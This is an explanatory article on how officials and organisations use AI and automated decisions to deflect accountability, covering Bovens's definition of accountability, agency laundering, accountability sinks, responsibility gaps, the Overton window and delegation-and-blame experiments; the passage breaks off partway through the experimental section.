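# Using AI to avoid responsibility for contested political acts and to shift what the public accepts

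## Accountability, automated decisions and the range of acceptable policy

Governments, parties, companies and campaign groups use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, screen people, draft policy and write political messages. A person who uses software to carry out an act that affects others can afterwards attribute the act to the software. An *AI proxy* is an AI system through which a person or organisation acts or speaks in this way. An *automated decision* is a decision that software makes, or that an official adopts from software with little change. In May 2026, a US federal judge ruled that the largest mass termination of grants in the history of the National Endowment for the Humanities was unlawful. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that staff of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had described using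 ChatGPT and a set of keywords to carry out the terminations.

Whether an arrangement like this lets anyone avoid answering for their actions depends on what accountability is. Any longer-term effect on politics depends on how the public's sense of acceptable policy shifts, which is usually modelled with the Overton window.

### Who answers to whom

Accountability is an old practice. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), a survey of the concept written for people who build AI agents, describes how elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence.

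Most work on algorithms borrows its modern definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. By Bovens's definition, an actor is accountable to a forum if it has to explain and defend what it did, if the forum can question it and reach a verdict, and if it may then face consequences. The actor can be an official or an agency, and the forum can be a parliament, court, auditor, superior or journalist.

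The definition deliberately leaves out several things that people often call accountability. Publishing data is transparency, which helps a forum but does not oblige any particular body to examine the data. Consulting the public before a decision is participation rather than accountability, which comes afterwards. On the last element, some scholars thought that reporting, justifying and debating were enough, but Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is merely providing information. He softens "sanction" to "consequences" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but still gets people redress.

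Moral responsibility, political accountability and legal liability are different. Suppose software used by a ministry wrongly stops a family's housing benefit.

Trystan Goetze's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) sets out the standard philosophical view of blame, that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they controlled the action that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. If software made a decision that nobody approved or could have predicted, perhaps nobody meets both conditions.

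The political question is who has to explain the matter to parliament, and a minister's ignorance is a poor excuse for not doing so. Voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each owes an explanation to those who delegated the power. A minister may lose office over an error for which no one would blame them personally.

Legal liability is the duty to compensate or be punished for a harm. Courts decide it by standards set in statutes or earlier cases, which is why Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) notes that the law commonly sorts harmful acts into intentional, reckless and negligent ones. The law can also impose liability without fault, for example on makers of hazardous materials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum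 argued in the 1990s for treating software developers the same way.

So the ministry might owe the family money, and the minister might owe parliament an explanation, while no individual deserves much blame. "The system did it" amounts to saying "I was not in control" or "I did not know", which at best answers the question of moral blame. Even when that is true, it does not settle who has to explain the decision or pay compensation.

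### The 1979 slide

The usual summary of the problem comes from a page of an IBM training session: "A computer can never be held accountable", so a computer "must never make a management decision".

The page's origin is poorly documented. Simon Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post of February 2017. The person who posted it dated the page to internal training in 1979 and later reported that a flood had destroyed the original. IBM's archivist searched several times and found nothing. IBM's website nonetheless carries the quotation at the head of Doug Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, credited to a 1979 training manual. Contributors to the forum Metabunk read some of the text that shows through the paper from another sheet. It describes a "computer mandate" in which the computer has whatever authority the social environment grants,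 its responsibility is to perform as the programmer directed, and its accountability is "none whatsoever". One contributor took this text as a sign that the page is a real handout and not an elaborate hoax, which seems reasonable, though nobody has confirmed it.

The slide's argument has a sound premise but also a gap. The premise holds under Bovens's definition of accountability. A program can print reasons, but it has no obligation to anyone and suffers no consequences from anything a forum does to it. Nissenbaum, whose 1996 work Cooper and colleagues update, compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but has no intentions.

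The conclusion also depends on the claim that handing a decision to a computer takes it away from the people who could have answered for it. A Metabunk contributor rejected this, arguing that whoever delegated the authority is "certainly accountable". That is right in principle, but holding them accountable can be hard in practice, as Goetze shows with a loan application. An applicant whom a human adviser turns down can ask for reasons, dispute them, and go to the adviser's supervisor or to a regulator. If software turns the applicant down, they may get no reasons, cannot raise a fact that the form has no field for (such as being a student), and may not know whom to petition. The bank still ought to answer for the decision, but the applicant has no obvious way to make it do so.

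Andy Masley makes a different objection in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*. He argues that people hold computers to far higher standards than they hold each other, and can monitor and alter a program in ways they could never monitor or alter an employee. He sees social punishment, which a computer cannot suffer, as only a means to an end. This is a good reply when the worry is error, since a bank can correct faulty software across every branch at once, but it is much weaker when the dispute is about the goal. If an official wanted a certain group's applications refused, and the software refused them, there is no malfunction to repair, but the official still has not explained the decision.

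### The Overton window

The *Overton window* is the range of policies a politician can support at a given time without seeming too extreme to hold office. It is named after Joseph Overton, who was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the Mackinac Center (2025), in the mid-1990s he wanted to show potential donors how an organisation that takes no part in elections and doesn't vote on bills could still influence policy.

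Overton's idea was to arrange every possible policy on an issue from the least government intervention to the most. He drew the scale vertically, with "more free" at the top, so that nobody would confuse it with left and right. On schooling, the scale runs from no government involvement to compulsory attendance at federally controlled schools, and almost no politician endorses either extreme. The policies that politicians do support are next to one another on the scale, and that range is the window. It can move up or down, widen or narrow. Overton died in 2003, and his colleague Joseph Lehman built a presentation around the idea and named it after him.

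In the theory's original form, politicians follow social change. When the television host Glenn Beck told viewers in 2009 that politicians move the window, Lehman (2009) replied that this was "a rare and special case". On his account, social change comes first, then political change, then policy. A politician who backs a policy outside the window either is one of the few leaders who can shift it or will face a very hard re-election campaign. The Mackinac Center gives drunk driving as an example of a shift. American society was lenient about it in 1980, when Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving after her daughter's death. The campaign took decades, but all 50 states now have tough penalties, and a politician who proposed relaxing them would be very unpopular.

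The Overton window can also shift quickly. In *The Overton Window*, an essay for The Daily Wire, Lehman describes how the COVID-19 pandemic moved the window almost overnight, so that the public tolerated closures and travel bans it would have rejected weeks earlier. He adds that a shift always involves persuading people to prefer a new policy "or at least accept" it. The Mackinac Center's *A Brief Explanation of The Overton Window* acknowledges that falsehoods and mistakes can also persuade people, and cites the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which contributed to support for the war.

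People now use the term at least as often for a deliberate strategy. Overton's own idea was already partly strategic. Rebecca Brown of Oxford explains that he thought think tanks should spend less effort on pressing particular policies and more on making unthinkable ones discussable. Laura Marsh traced the later history in The New Republic in 2016. Lehman ran training sessions for other right-leaning think tanks. In 2006 the commentator Joshua Treviño credited a "conscious decision to shift the Overton Window" with bringing homeschooling and school vouchers into normal debate. In 2010 Beck published a best-selling thriller in which a public relations man uses the window to manipulate the country. One of its characters explains how placing a false extreme at each end makes the choices in the middle look moderate. Marsh thinks the novel is why saying that the window has moved now implies that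 someone has manipulated it.

Marsh also doubts that the theory explains much, because it draws attention to the activists who supposedly push the window and away from the voters whose opinions change. In her view, Donald Trump did not have to move a consensus rightward in 2016, because a bloc of voters already wanted what he proposed. A divided country may also have a separate window for each party and no national one. If she is right, an act can become ordinary to one party's supporters and stay outrageous to everyone else, so anyone who claims that the window has moved should specify whose window they mean.

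### The manoeuvre, step by step

With both ideas in hand, the use of an AI proxy to avoid answering for a contested act comes apart into four steps:

1. A person chooses a goal, and usually also the system, the instructions and the data.
2. The AI system produces an output, such as a score, a list of names, a draft rule or a video.
3. Someone acts on the output or publishes it.
4. When a challenge comes, the person disowns the act: the system decided it, or got it wrong, or said it.

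There may be a fifth. Other people do the same thing, nobody suffers for it, and the act begins to look normal.

Disowning an act undermines accountability at its first stage. Before a forum can question or judge anyone, it needs an actor who must answer for the act, and the most obvious candidate has blamed a machine. This can work even when the audience knows that machines have no intentions. Cooper and colleagues, drawing on Nissenbaum, observe that once people have found one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate the part that humans played in it. Philosophers call the deliberate version *agency laundering*, which means obscuring one's own moral responsibility by having a technology or process act, and letting it block demands for an account.

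Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately. Philosophers and lawyers write about who is responsible for what a system does, psychologists run experiments on delegation and blame, and political scientists measure how norms change. The least tested link is between disowning an act and people coming to see it as normal.

That link has theoretical support. Bovens writes that accountability is one way norms are reproduced and adjusted, and that officials who expect a bad verdict change their plans beforehand. Without a hearing and a verdict, nobody restates the norm in public or gives the next official a reason for caution. This is an inference from how accountability normally works, not a measured effect.

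Overton's model only partly supports the link. The edge of the window is the point at which a policy starts to lose a politician votes. An official who can blame software for an unpopular act avoids some of that loss, and so can act outside the window without moving it. The window moves only if the public comes to accept the act, which, on Lehman's account, politicians can rarely bring about by themselves. Blaming a machine might even slow that change, since an official who says "that was a computer error" has conceded that the act was wrong. Evidence that officials escape blame this way therefore does not show that public norms have shifted.

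### Honest, careless and evasive delegation

Most people who delegate a task to software are not trying to avoid responsibility. *Honest delegation* means using a system for a job it suits while remaining ready to explain and correct the results. Goetze, though no enthusiast for automated decisions, accepts that software can save time and labour on routine decisions with clear and consistent criteria, and that a simple credit check could be essentially the same whether a person or a computer performs it. In *careless delegation*, the deployer (the person or organisation that puts the system to use) does not first find out how it fails or who will deal with complaints. The deployer does not plan to escape blame, but may find afterwards that nobody can account for the results. In *deliberate evasion*, the deployer uses the system partly because it may let them disown the result.

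Carelessness and evasion can look identical from outside, because both leave an output, an injured person and an official who says the computer did it. Nissenbaum worried that people would fail to step forward "due to genuine puzzlement or intentional avoidance", and a denial alone is not enough to tell which is the reason.

Machine learning has made it harder to tell when blaming a "bug" is just an excuse. Cooper and colleagues suggest that in 1996 it may have been plain that calling an error a "bug" was a ploy to dodge blame. Systems that learn statistical patterns from data make some errors however well developers build them, so the excuse is now more often plausible. Cooper and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a skin cancer detection program that is 94 per cent accurate in testing. When it misclassifies a patient, the developers can say that they expected some errors, and they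 may be right. If its accuracy falls well below 94 per cent in use, they can still blame a "bug" when the cause was negligence. A deployer who wanted a harmful result could make the same excuse.

Responsibility is harder to assign when many people are involved. One team frames the task, another trains the model, a contractor installs it and an official signs the letters, so each can blame the others. In Bonderud's article, the consultant Guy Pearce says that shared accountability "often leads to no accountability". Proving intent usually requires documents or testimony that show what somebody wanted before the system ran, and outsiders seldom have either.

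A forum does not always need proof of intent. Bovens describes ways around the problem of many hands that were available before AI. A court can hold the whole organisation responsible without establishing which employee did what. A parliament can call the minister to answer for everyone below. Both methods work equally well against carelessness and deliberate evasion because neither depends on intent. But they can punish the wrong person. A minister may take the blame for a contractor's mistake, and an official who planned the whole act may never have to appear.

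## How an automated system can hide who is responsible

An official can plan an act and avoid answering for it if someone or something else appears to have made the decision. A computer or a committee can serve this purpose. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Rubel, Castro and Pham imagine a university department whose chair wants to cut its courses in phlogiston studies. She has the authority to do this herself, but would rather avoid the anger of the colleagues who teach them. So she hands the curriculum to a committee whose members, she knows, all want the same cut. When her colleagues complain, she replies that the committee made the decision.

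Her reply is true, since the committee did decide. But her colleagues would like to know why she wanted the courses gone, and her reply only lets them ask why she set up a committee.

### Five conditions for agency laundering

Rubel and colleagues build their definition from this example. A person or organisation launders its agency when all of the following hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
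2. It ensures that something else (a process, a person or a system) is part of the cause of what happens there.
3. It presents that other thing, openly or by implication, as neutral, relevant, reliable or otherwise morally fit for the job.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the result itself.
5. It therefore fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

The name comes from money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of a legitimate business.

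To explain the first condition, Rubel and colleagues borrow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks a ship. The captain's role includes keeping the ship safe, the drinking is a key part of why it sank, and, unless an illness explains the drinking, the captain knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. Someone in that position owes other people an explanation of their reasons and intentions. On this view, laundering is wrong because it stops people from demanding that explanation, so the chair launders her agency even if phlogiston studies deserved to be cut.

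A second version of the story shows why the fifth condition is needed. This chair also wants the cut and knows how the committee will vote, but she convenes it because she believes that departments should govern themselves. The first four conditions may well hold, but the fifth does not, because she only has to explain setting up the committee, and she can explain that honestly. But the two chairs would leave identical paperwork, so an accuser who cannot prove what a real official wanted must at least show what the official's explanation left out.

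The definition also excludes some ordinary lies, because laundering requires a system that does some of the work. A clerk who mistypes a name and blames the computer has not laundered responsibility, because the computer played no part in the mistake.

### Four uses of software

In 2017 reporters from ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, used Facebook's advertising software to target people in a category called "Jew hater". The category had a little over 2,200 members, too few for an effective advertisement, and the software suggested other categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook said that algorithms had created the categories from what users entered in their profiles, and promised to address the problem. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote that the company "never intended or anticipated" such a use.

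Rubel and colleagues believe her but still call this laundering. Facebook had chosen to let software generate and sell the categories with almost no human checking, which saved labour costs. By selling them, it implied that they were fit to use. In its explanation, the company pointed to the algorithm and did not mention its own choice to run it with so little checking.

This case is less clear than the committee case, since the chair knew what result she would get and Facebook did not. Rubel and colleagues answer that a company can launder whatever degree of responsibility it has, even if it was only negligent, and that Facebook's promise to fix the problem showed that the problem was within its control. But Facebook explained how the categories had arisen, so whether it failed the fifth condition depends on how full an explanation one thinks it owed.

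Uber's software for drivers is a clearer test because it uses two kinds of prompt to keep them working. One tells drivers that they are close to a personal goal, such as earning $50 in a shift. The other predicts "surge pricing", the higher fares that Uber charges when passengers outnumber drivers. Rubel and colleagues find laundering only in the surge predictions. Uber's part in the goal reminders is obvious, and a spokesperson described them to The New York Times as a way to encourage driving. Uber also designed the surge system, and its predictions attract extra drivers, who make a surge less likely. A driver who goes to Times Square on New Year's Eve may therefore find ordinary fares. But a surge prediction looks like a report on conditions that Uber doesn't control. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of surge pricing: "We are not setting the price. The market is setting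 the price."

Critics call the goal reminders manipulative, and they may be right. That would be a different wrong. A company can manipulate people quite openly.

The Houston school district used EVAAS, a proprietary program that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. In the first three years, the district removed between 20 and 25 per cent of the teachers it had rated ineffective. It defended the program as a reliable measure of student progress, which is not the same as a teacher's contribution to that progress. The American Statistical Association warned in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on test scores, and that rankings of teachers based on those scores are unstable. The district therefore had poor grounds for telling teachers that they were losing their jobs for being ineffective. Rubel and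 colleagues count this as laundering, and think it worse than laundering by a private firm because the public has a stake in how its schools treat people. The teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal court agreed with their claim that the district had denied them due process.

In their last case, Rubel and colleagues find no laundering by the courts. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge had a report that included scores from COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer had made clear that it was not for use in sentencing. COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk, and the judge gave him a sentence in the maximum range. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had cited independent reasons for it. The court also prohibited judges from using the scores to decide whether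 to imprison someone or for how long, and required warnings on every report that includes a COMPAS score. Rubel and colleagues reason that the ruling holds the trial judge responsible for the sentence. They would have found laundering if the judge had simply written that he agreed with the program.

That seems generous, because Rubel and colleagues admit that the judge may have found his reasons after seeing the score. They say he would then have obscured the program's influence and not his own, so the definition would not apply. But Loomis would still not have had a true account of why he got that sentence. Requiring judges to give independent reasons cannot ensure that those reasons determined the sentence.

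### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies uses the term *accountability sink* for a rule, procedure or system that stops affected people's complaints from reaching anyone who can change the decision. Unlike laundering, which is something a person or organisation does, an accountability sink is an arrangement that can protect decision makers even when none of them is hiding anything.

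*Accountability sinks*, an essay cross-posted from the blog 250bpm, quotes Davies's account of 440 ground squirrels that arrived at Schiphol airport near Amsterdam in April 1999 without import papers. The airline KLM could not forward them to the customer in Athens, and nobody was able to correct the error or send them back. Airport staff put all of them into an industrial shredder on an order from the Dutch agriculture ministry. KLM said afterwards that the staff had acted "formally correctly" but had made an "assessment mistake". Davies doubts that anyone had ever told them they were supposed to assess anything. The workers could see what the order meant but had no authority to overrule the government. The people who wrote the rule had that authority, but probably thought of the shredder as a threat that would make people careful with their paperwork.

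For an accountability sink to work, Davies writes, it "has to break a link" by keeping the affected person's feedback from changing how the system operates. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on Davies's book, gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest arrives to find that the room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and the executive never hears about the problem.

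The Houston school district had also kept complaints from leading to corrections. It told teachers that it could not correct an individual score, because changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district and might alter every other teacher's report. Facebook, by contrast, changed its advertising system after ProPublica's story. So if Rubel and colleagues are right that Facebook laundered its agency, a company can do that and still respond to complaints, at least when reporters make them.

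Sometimes there is no decision to trace. Davies's example is Fox News, which repeatedly broadcast false stories about voting machines made by Dominion. Nobody there seems to have explicitly decided to lie. People understood that they had to keep the audience figures up, and the stories followed from that. Similarly, an organisation that gives software a number to maximise can get a result that nobody ordered.

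Davies also proposes a law that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they are able to change it. This explains why shouting at an airline's gate attendant is pointless. Taken literally, though, the law would let people escape accountability by giving up the power to change a decision in advance. Houston's administrators could have said truthfully that they were unable to correct a score, but they had adopted a system whose scores could not be corrected. Moral philosophers treat a drunken captain similarly, tracing his responsibility back to his decision to drink.

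Some accountability sinks are useful. In the Salon interview *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies says he set out to write a book about how terrible managers were, but after a year had "an attack of intellectual honesty". No modern economy could run if individuals had to make every decision and answer for it personally. People also want judges to follow written law rather than personal preference. The 250bpm essay adds the example of academic tenure, which protects scholars who take risks in their research.

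Its most useful example is a 1991 plane crash in Los Angeles. An air traffic controller, Robin Lee Wascher, cleared a jet to land on a runway where another plane was waiting, and 35 people died. She told her supervisor what she thought had happened and later testified about it, and nobody punished her. Because she explained herself, investigators could look beyond her mistake to problems in how the airport handled traffic, including broken radar and distracting extra duties. Protecting her from blame kept information moving to the people who could change things, whereas an accountability sink protects people from blame by cutting that information off. Davies told Salon that the feedback link needs rebuilding, "not accountability per se".

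An accountability sink doesn't have to involve a computer. Davies calls the market "a fantastic accountability sink", because politicians can blame the bond market for their own choices and treat those choices as facts of nature. Kalanick similarly blamed the market for the price of a taxi ride. A Working Library concludes that AI expands a way of avoiding accountability that large organisations already had.

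### Saying that the AI decided

The way an organisation explains its decisions can also discourage complaints. Suppose a bank employee tells an applicant, "The algorithm decided that you don't qualify," perhaps only to make a complicated process understandable. *The Algorithm Decides* (Johnston, 2023) argues that such explanations can unintentionally launder agency. They describe the software as if it were a person who had weighed the case, so responsibility seems to pass from the bank to something that cannot bear it. This makes it harder for the applicant to see whom to challenge.

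Rubel and colleagues leave open whether laundering has to be intentional, though they think their definition allows for accidents. Their definition does seem to fit the bank. The bank is responsible for its lending, the software contributes to the result, and the word "decided" implies that the software exercised judgement. The explanation leaves out the people who chose the criteria. The chair with democratic principles was innocent because her explanation was complete, whereas the bank's is incomplete even if the bank meant well.

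Similar wording appears in law and policy. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to statutes in which AI tools "make" consequential decisions. This wording treats a program's output and the decision by a person or institution to use it as one event. People also choose the training data, the objective and the threshold above which a score has consequences. Brookings recommends that statutes use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for software, and keep "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal or material effects. A statute should say that a certain contractor runs a face-matching program, built by a certain developer from specified data, with defined thresholds, rather than that AI verifies identity. Brookings adds that technology firms have a commercial reason to prefer the looser language, since saying that a system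 "decided" something draws attention away from the company that configured and sold it.

Johnston and Brookings argue that this effect exists but do not measure it. Wording is also only part of the problem, and Brookings itself expects precise language to help only "at the margin". A letter that described the software accurately but gave no address for an appeal would be a better accountability sink than one that said the computer refused a claim but named an officer who could reverse the refusal.

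### Is anybody responsible?

Laundering responsibility requires a responsible person who hides. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that when machines learn, there may be no such person. The paper starts from the usual practice, in which the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which explains how the machine will behave.

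A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so no manual can describe its behaviour in advance. Matthias gives the example of lifts in an office tower. The control software learns by trial and error where to send them, and one day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses a meeting, at a financial cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the software will eventually minimise average waiting times, but cannot predict what it will do on a particular morning. Such a system learns by making errors, so they are not defects in the usual sense. Human supervision often cannot help, because the software works too fast or has information the supervisor lacks.

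The only other premise Matthias needs is the standard view that blame requires control and foresight. Society can then either give up learning machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a *responsibility gap*, where no person seems to meet the conditions for being responsible for certain harms.

In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher described a related problem, which he called the retribution gap. When a robot causes serious harm, people still want to find a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, but the robot cannot deserve it and its makers may not either. One danger is that people will blame a scapegoat, perhaps an operator who had little control over the machine.

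Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias identified only one gap out of at least four:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for a harm, such as a crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented. This is Matthias's gap.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own actions to each other. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
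- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation for what a public agency has decided.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

The public accountability gap matters most for contested political acts, and it can arise without any machine learning. When an agency automates its casework, discretion moves from the officers who met applicants to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who manage the data. Many of them work for private contractors, who don't answer to voters and may refuse to disclose how their systems work. Agencies also pass data to each other, so someone with an error in their file may not be able to find out who put it there.

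This is a new form of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson in 1980 called the *problem of many hands*: so many people contribute to what an organisation does that no one of them seems responsible for the result. Loi and Spielkamp's *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) gives an example from recruitment. A public employee uses software to rank job applicants. Her managers encourage her to use it for every vacancy, give her little time and train her badly, so she doesn't know that it is unsuitable for some posts. If a rejected candidate asks why, she can say that the software seemed the fairest and most accurate method available to her. Her answer is sincere but worthless as a justification, and blaming her would not produce a better one. The candidate may have a right to an explanation from her but not from her managers or the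 software company, who made the choices that mattered. The same problem could arise with software that is easy to understand, and Loi and Spielkamp doubt that opaque AI models create a wholly new kind of accountability problem.

Other philosophers deny that the gap exists, or that it matters. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller pointed out in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care. Society accepts this, and they think it can accept the same of machines if engineers keep the risk as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for a system that behaves unpredictably.

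Johannes Himmelreich attacked the premise about control in a 2019 paper on autonomous weapons. He argued that a commander who orders a machine into action can have enough control to be responsible for what it does, simply by being in command. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) holds that the ways we hold people responsible are flexible enough to take in new technology. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the way people suspend resentment when they realise that its target, such as a car, is not a proper one. Peter Königs (2022) asked defenders of the gap to say more precisely when it occurs and why anyone should worry about it.

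These replies do not all agree, since Himmelreich finds a responsible person where Simpson and Müller accept that there may be none. But Himmelreich's point about command applies well to government. A minister who orders an agency to screen people may not foresee whom it will flag, whether a program or officials do the screening. Matthias partly concedes something similar in a footnote, where he allows that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as "a different point". It is the main point when the complaint is about a government's choice to use a system. Almost twenty years later, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap would mean tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore rules.

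### A gap only has to look real

An official can blame an AI system without a real responsibility gap. A real gap would even rule out laundering under Rubel and colleagues' definition, because its first condition is that whoever launders must be morally responsible for the area in question. If nobody is responsible, "nobody could have known" is an honest answer.

Rubel and colleagues make the point with another of Matthias's examples, a robot pet that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. Suppose the manufacturer never fully tested whether the robot could knock over a toddler. The manufacturer is responsible for selling the robot in that state, whatever the robot learned later. If the manufacturer then says the learning process was opaque and it could not have anticipated the injury, it is laundering its agency by claiming a responsibility gap.

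Real responsibility gaps may make invented ones easier to believe, just as real software errors make it easier to blame a "bug". Academic language can also help people who invent gaps. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, say that a gap occurs whenever there is "an apparent chasm" in how people ordinarily assign responsibility, so the appearance of a gap is enough to meet their definition. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, use their title phrase to describe how unprepared the law is for the AI agents companies are releasing, which delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents. They want to close the vacuum, but a company in trouble could quote the phrase in its own defence.

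Asking about the deployer's earlier choices can expose a false responsibility gap. Even if nobody can explain why a program produced a certain name, the deployer can say what it wanted the program for, how it tested the program, what error rate it accepted and who could stop it. The opacity of machine learning does not explain a failure to answer these questions.

### Designing the sinks out

If an accountability sink depends on such choices, people can also choose not to build one. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) make this argument for government in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people have masked by mistakenly treating something unsuitable, such as an AI system, as a moral agent. They argue that AI does not make these sinks inevitable and that they result from "design decisions" about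 the technology and the institution. They want people to regard any design that permits an ethics sink as plainly negligent.

Schmitz and Bryson have a practical reason for refusing to hold the software itself responsible. Bureaucracies control officials through promotion, demotion and the threat of punishment, which work because people reliably care about their status and liberty. Programmers can make a system respond to penalties, but they or its operators can remove that response just as easily. Proposals to make AI systems legal persons face the same difficulty. Schmitz and Bryson compare AI to an institution's muscles and ligaments, which add to its strength without choosing its direction.

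Schmitz and Bryson set three requirements for using AI in a bureaucracy. First, there must be a clear and just line of accountability to human beings for every decision the system affects. Those people must have real discretion as well as something to lose, because without discretion they are a *moral crumple zone*, humans who take the blame but have little control. Second, officials must be able to verify that the system works correctly. Third, an agency should introduce AI only where this weakens neither its faithfulness to the law nor its long-term stability. On this last point, they worry that replacing many officials, who have different consciences and can object or blow the whistle, may leave a bureaucracy less able to resist extreme policies.

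Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can meet the second requirement even when nobody understands a system's inner workings, because they need only check its results. If a program highlights the disputed points in two documents, a person can read the documents and see whether it is right. This argument is good for that kind of task but less convincing for predictions about people. An official cannot tell whether a high risk score is correct by inspecting the defendant, and if the court imprisons the defendant because of the score, nobody will find out what he would have done if released. Officials can check such a program only over many cases, which does little to show whether one defendant's score was correct.

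Schmitz and Bryson also argue that automation can make government more accountable. Officials may forget why they decided something, or never write it down. A well-designed digital system can automatically keep complete, searchable records of processes, decisions and who was accountable for them. An applicant screened by a program could then be better placed than one judged by an official with a private prejudice.

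But Schmitz and Bryson stress that nothing about digital systems guarantees this. Somebody has to specify what the system records and protect those records from alteration, and it is just as easy to design a system that deletes everything. They also warn that the myth of unaccountable AI can be self-fulfilling, because an agency that believes no AI system can be accountable may not bother to buy one that is.

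Their argument works best against carelessness. An official who wants a sink can read the three requirements and do the opposite, so someone outside the agency has to enforce them. A good log might show that an official ran a screening program four times with different thresholds before adopting its list. That would be strong evidence of what the official wanted, provided the agency had kept the log and a court or auditor could make the agency hand it over.

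## What experiments show about delegation and blame

Experiments let researchers set the choices people face and observe what they choose and how others react. Researchers have used them to study whether people do wrong more readily when a machine will carry it out, and whether others then blame them less. Either effect can occur without the other, since someone might delegate to ease their conscience and still get the full blame, or might escape blame without having planned to.

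### Delegating to another person

People avoided responsibility by delegating to each other long before they had computers. Economists study this with the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the recipient has no say. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which players repeatedly either divided the money themselves or hired agents to do it. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Players who felt uneasy about keeping everything could hire an agent who would do it for them.

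In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) added punishment to the game. Students in Zurich played in groups of four for 20 points. Player A could split the points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for the two receivers. A could also hand the choice to B, who gained as much as A from the unfair split and could not refuse to choose. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

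When A chose the unfair split directly, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, receivers took 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. Players in A's position seem to have expected this, since 17 per cent of them delegated when receivers could not punish and 56 per cent did when receivers could. Delegating was the most profitable choice, earning A 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair split directly.

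In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerised die that picked the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. This is closer to using a machine, since a die has no intentions and nobody can punish it. Receivers took 2.98 points from A when the die produced the unfair split, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly. A therefore escaped about a third of the punishment by using a die, and about two thirds by delegating to a person.

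Bartling and Fischbacher explain much of this with a measure of responsibility based on how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair result. If receivers correctly guess how often other players are unfair, they expect an unfair split with a probability of about 39 per cent before anyone moves, because 17 per cent of A players choose it and 56 per cent delegate to B players, 40 per cent of whom choose it (0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40 ≈ 0.39). Delegating raises the probability only to 40 per cent. If B then chooses the unfair split, the probability rises to 100 per cent, so B gets nearly all the responsibility.

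The department chair in Rubel, Castro and Pham's story is also to blame by this measure. She knew how her committee would vote, so she made the cut almost certain by convening it, and the vote added almost nothing to that likelihood.

The benefit of delegating persisted as players gained experience. Over ten rounds, receivers kept punishing mainly B, and the share of A players who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

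Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that players who acted selfishly through an intermediary were punished less and earned more than those who acted directly, even when the intermediary had no real power and could only choose between two unfair outcomes. The intermediary was punished more than if the first player had chosen directly, but this extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw.

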